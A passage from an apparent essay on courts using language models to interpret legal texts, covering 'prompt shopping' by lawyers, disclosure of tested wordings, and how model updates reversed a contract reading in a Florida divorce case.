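If f is 3 percent, 100 attempts give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. The lawyer may not need to change the wording. If ChatGPT answers "not in the traditional sense" 18 percent of the time, as in Lee and Egbert's test, asking the same question ten times gives an 86 percent chance of getting that answer at least once.

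Waldon and colleagues call the search for a favourable wording "prompt shopping". Newsom had argued that judges would find it harder to shop among chatbots than among dictionaries if they fully disclosed their research. Disclosing only the successful prompt isn't enough, because the failed attempts stay hidden. The other side can expose a rare result by running its own paraphrases, since most of them would produce a contrary answer. In a close dispute, both sides could easily find favourable wordings, and the judge would learn mainly that the model has no stable answer. Running paraphrases also takes time and skill, which a tenant without a lawyer may not have.

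A court could reduce the problem by having both sides agree on a set of wordings before anyone runs them, then requiring both to disclose every result. The court couldn't fully enforce this, since either side could test wordings privately before proposing them, but a neutral expert could add some that neither side had chosen.

### Whether anyone can rerun the model

A tester can have a model decide a case afresh 2,000 times, changing one detail at a time, which is impossible with a judge, who remembers the case. This is the strongest argument that a court can audit a model, but the testing requires that the same model still be available.

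One risk of using a model to interpret a contract is that a later version may favor the opposite answer, as a Florida divorce case shows. Under the couple's prenuptial agreement, millions of dollars depended on how long the marriage had lasted. The wife had filed for divorce, withdrawn her petition and filed again several years later, and the agreement didn't state which filing counted. In their 2024 article, Arbel and Hoffman reported that an OpenAI model gave the word "second" a probability of about 95 percent and "first" less than 1 percent. OpenAI then withdrew the model. When Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein tried a later version, "first" was more than twice as likely as "second".

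Even within the later version, the result depended on how the answer began. After "the", "first" filing was twice as likely as "second", but after "the date of the", "second" was five times as likely as "first". A court that looked at only one of these probabilities would have had a precise but unreliable answer.

Arbel and Hoffman suggest that parties name a model in the contract and run the agreement through it before signing to see how it fills any gaps. If the contract doesn't specify a version, they propose that courts use the latest one. The divorce case is a good reason to avoid that default, because an update could reverse the reading that the parties had checked. Naming an exact version is safer, but the company may have withdrawn it by the time a dispute arises.

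Open models avoid this problem, since anyone can keep a copy, and Waldon and colleagues recommend them for legal work. They also recommend recording every setting, because a commercial chatbot may add hidden instructions or use earlier conversations. Parties could store an open model and the prompts they had tested with their contract. The stored copy would keep its biases, but both sides could have looked for them before signing.
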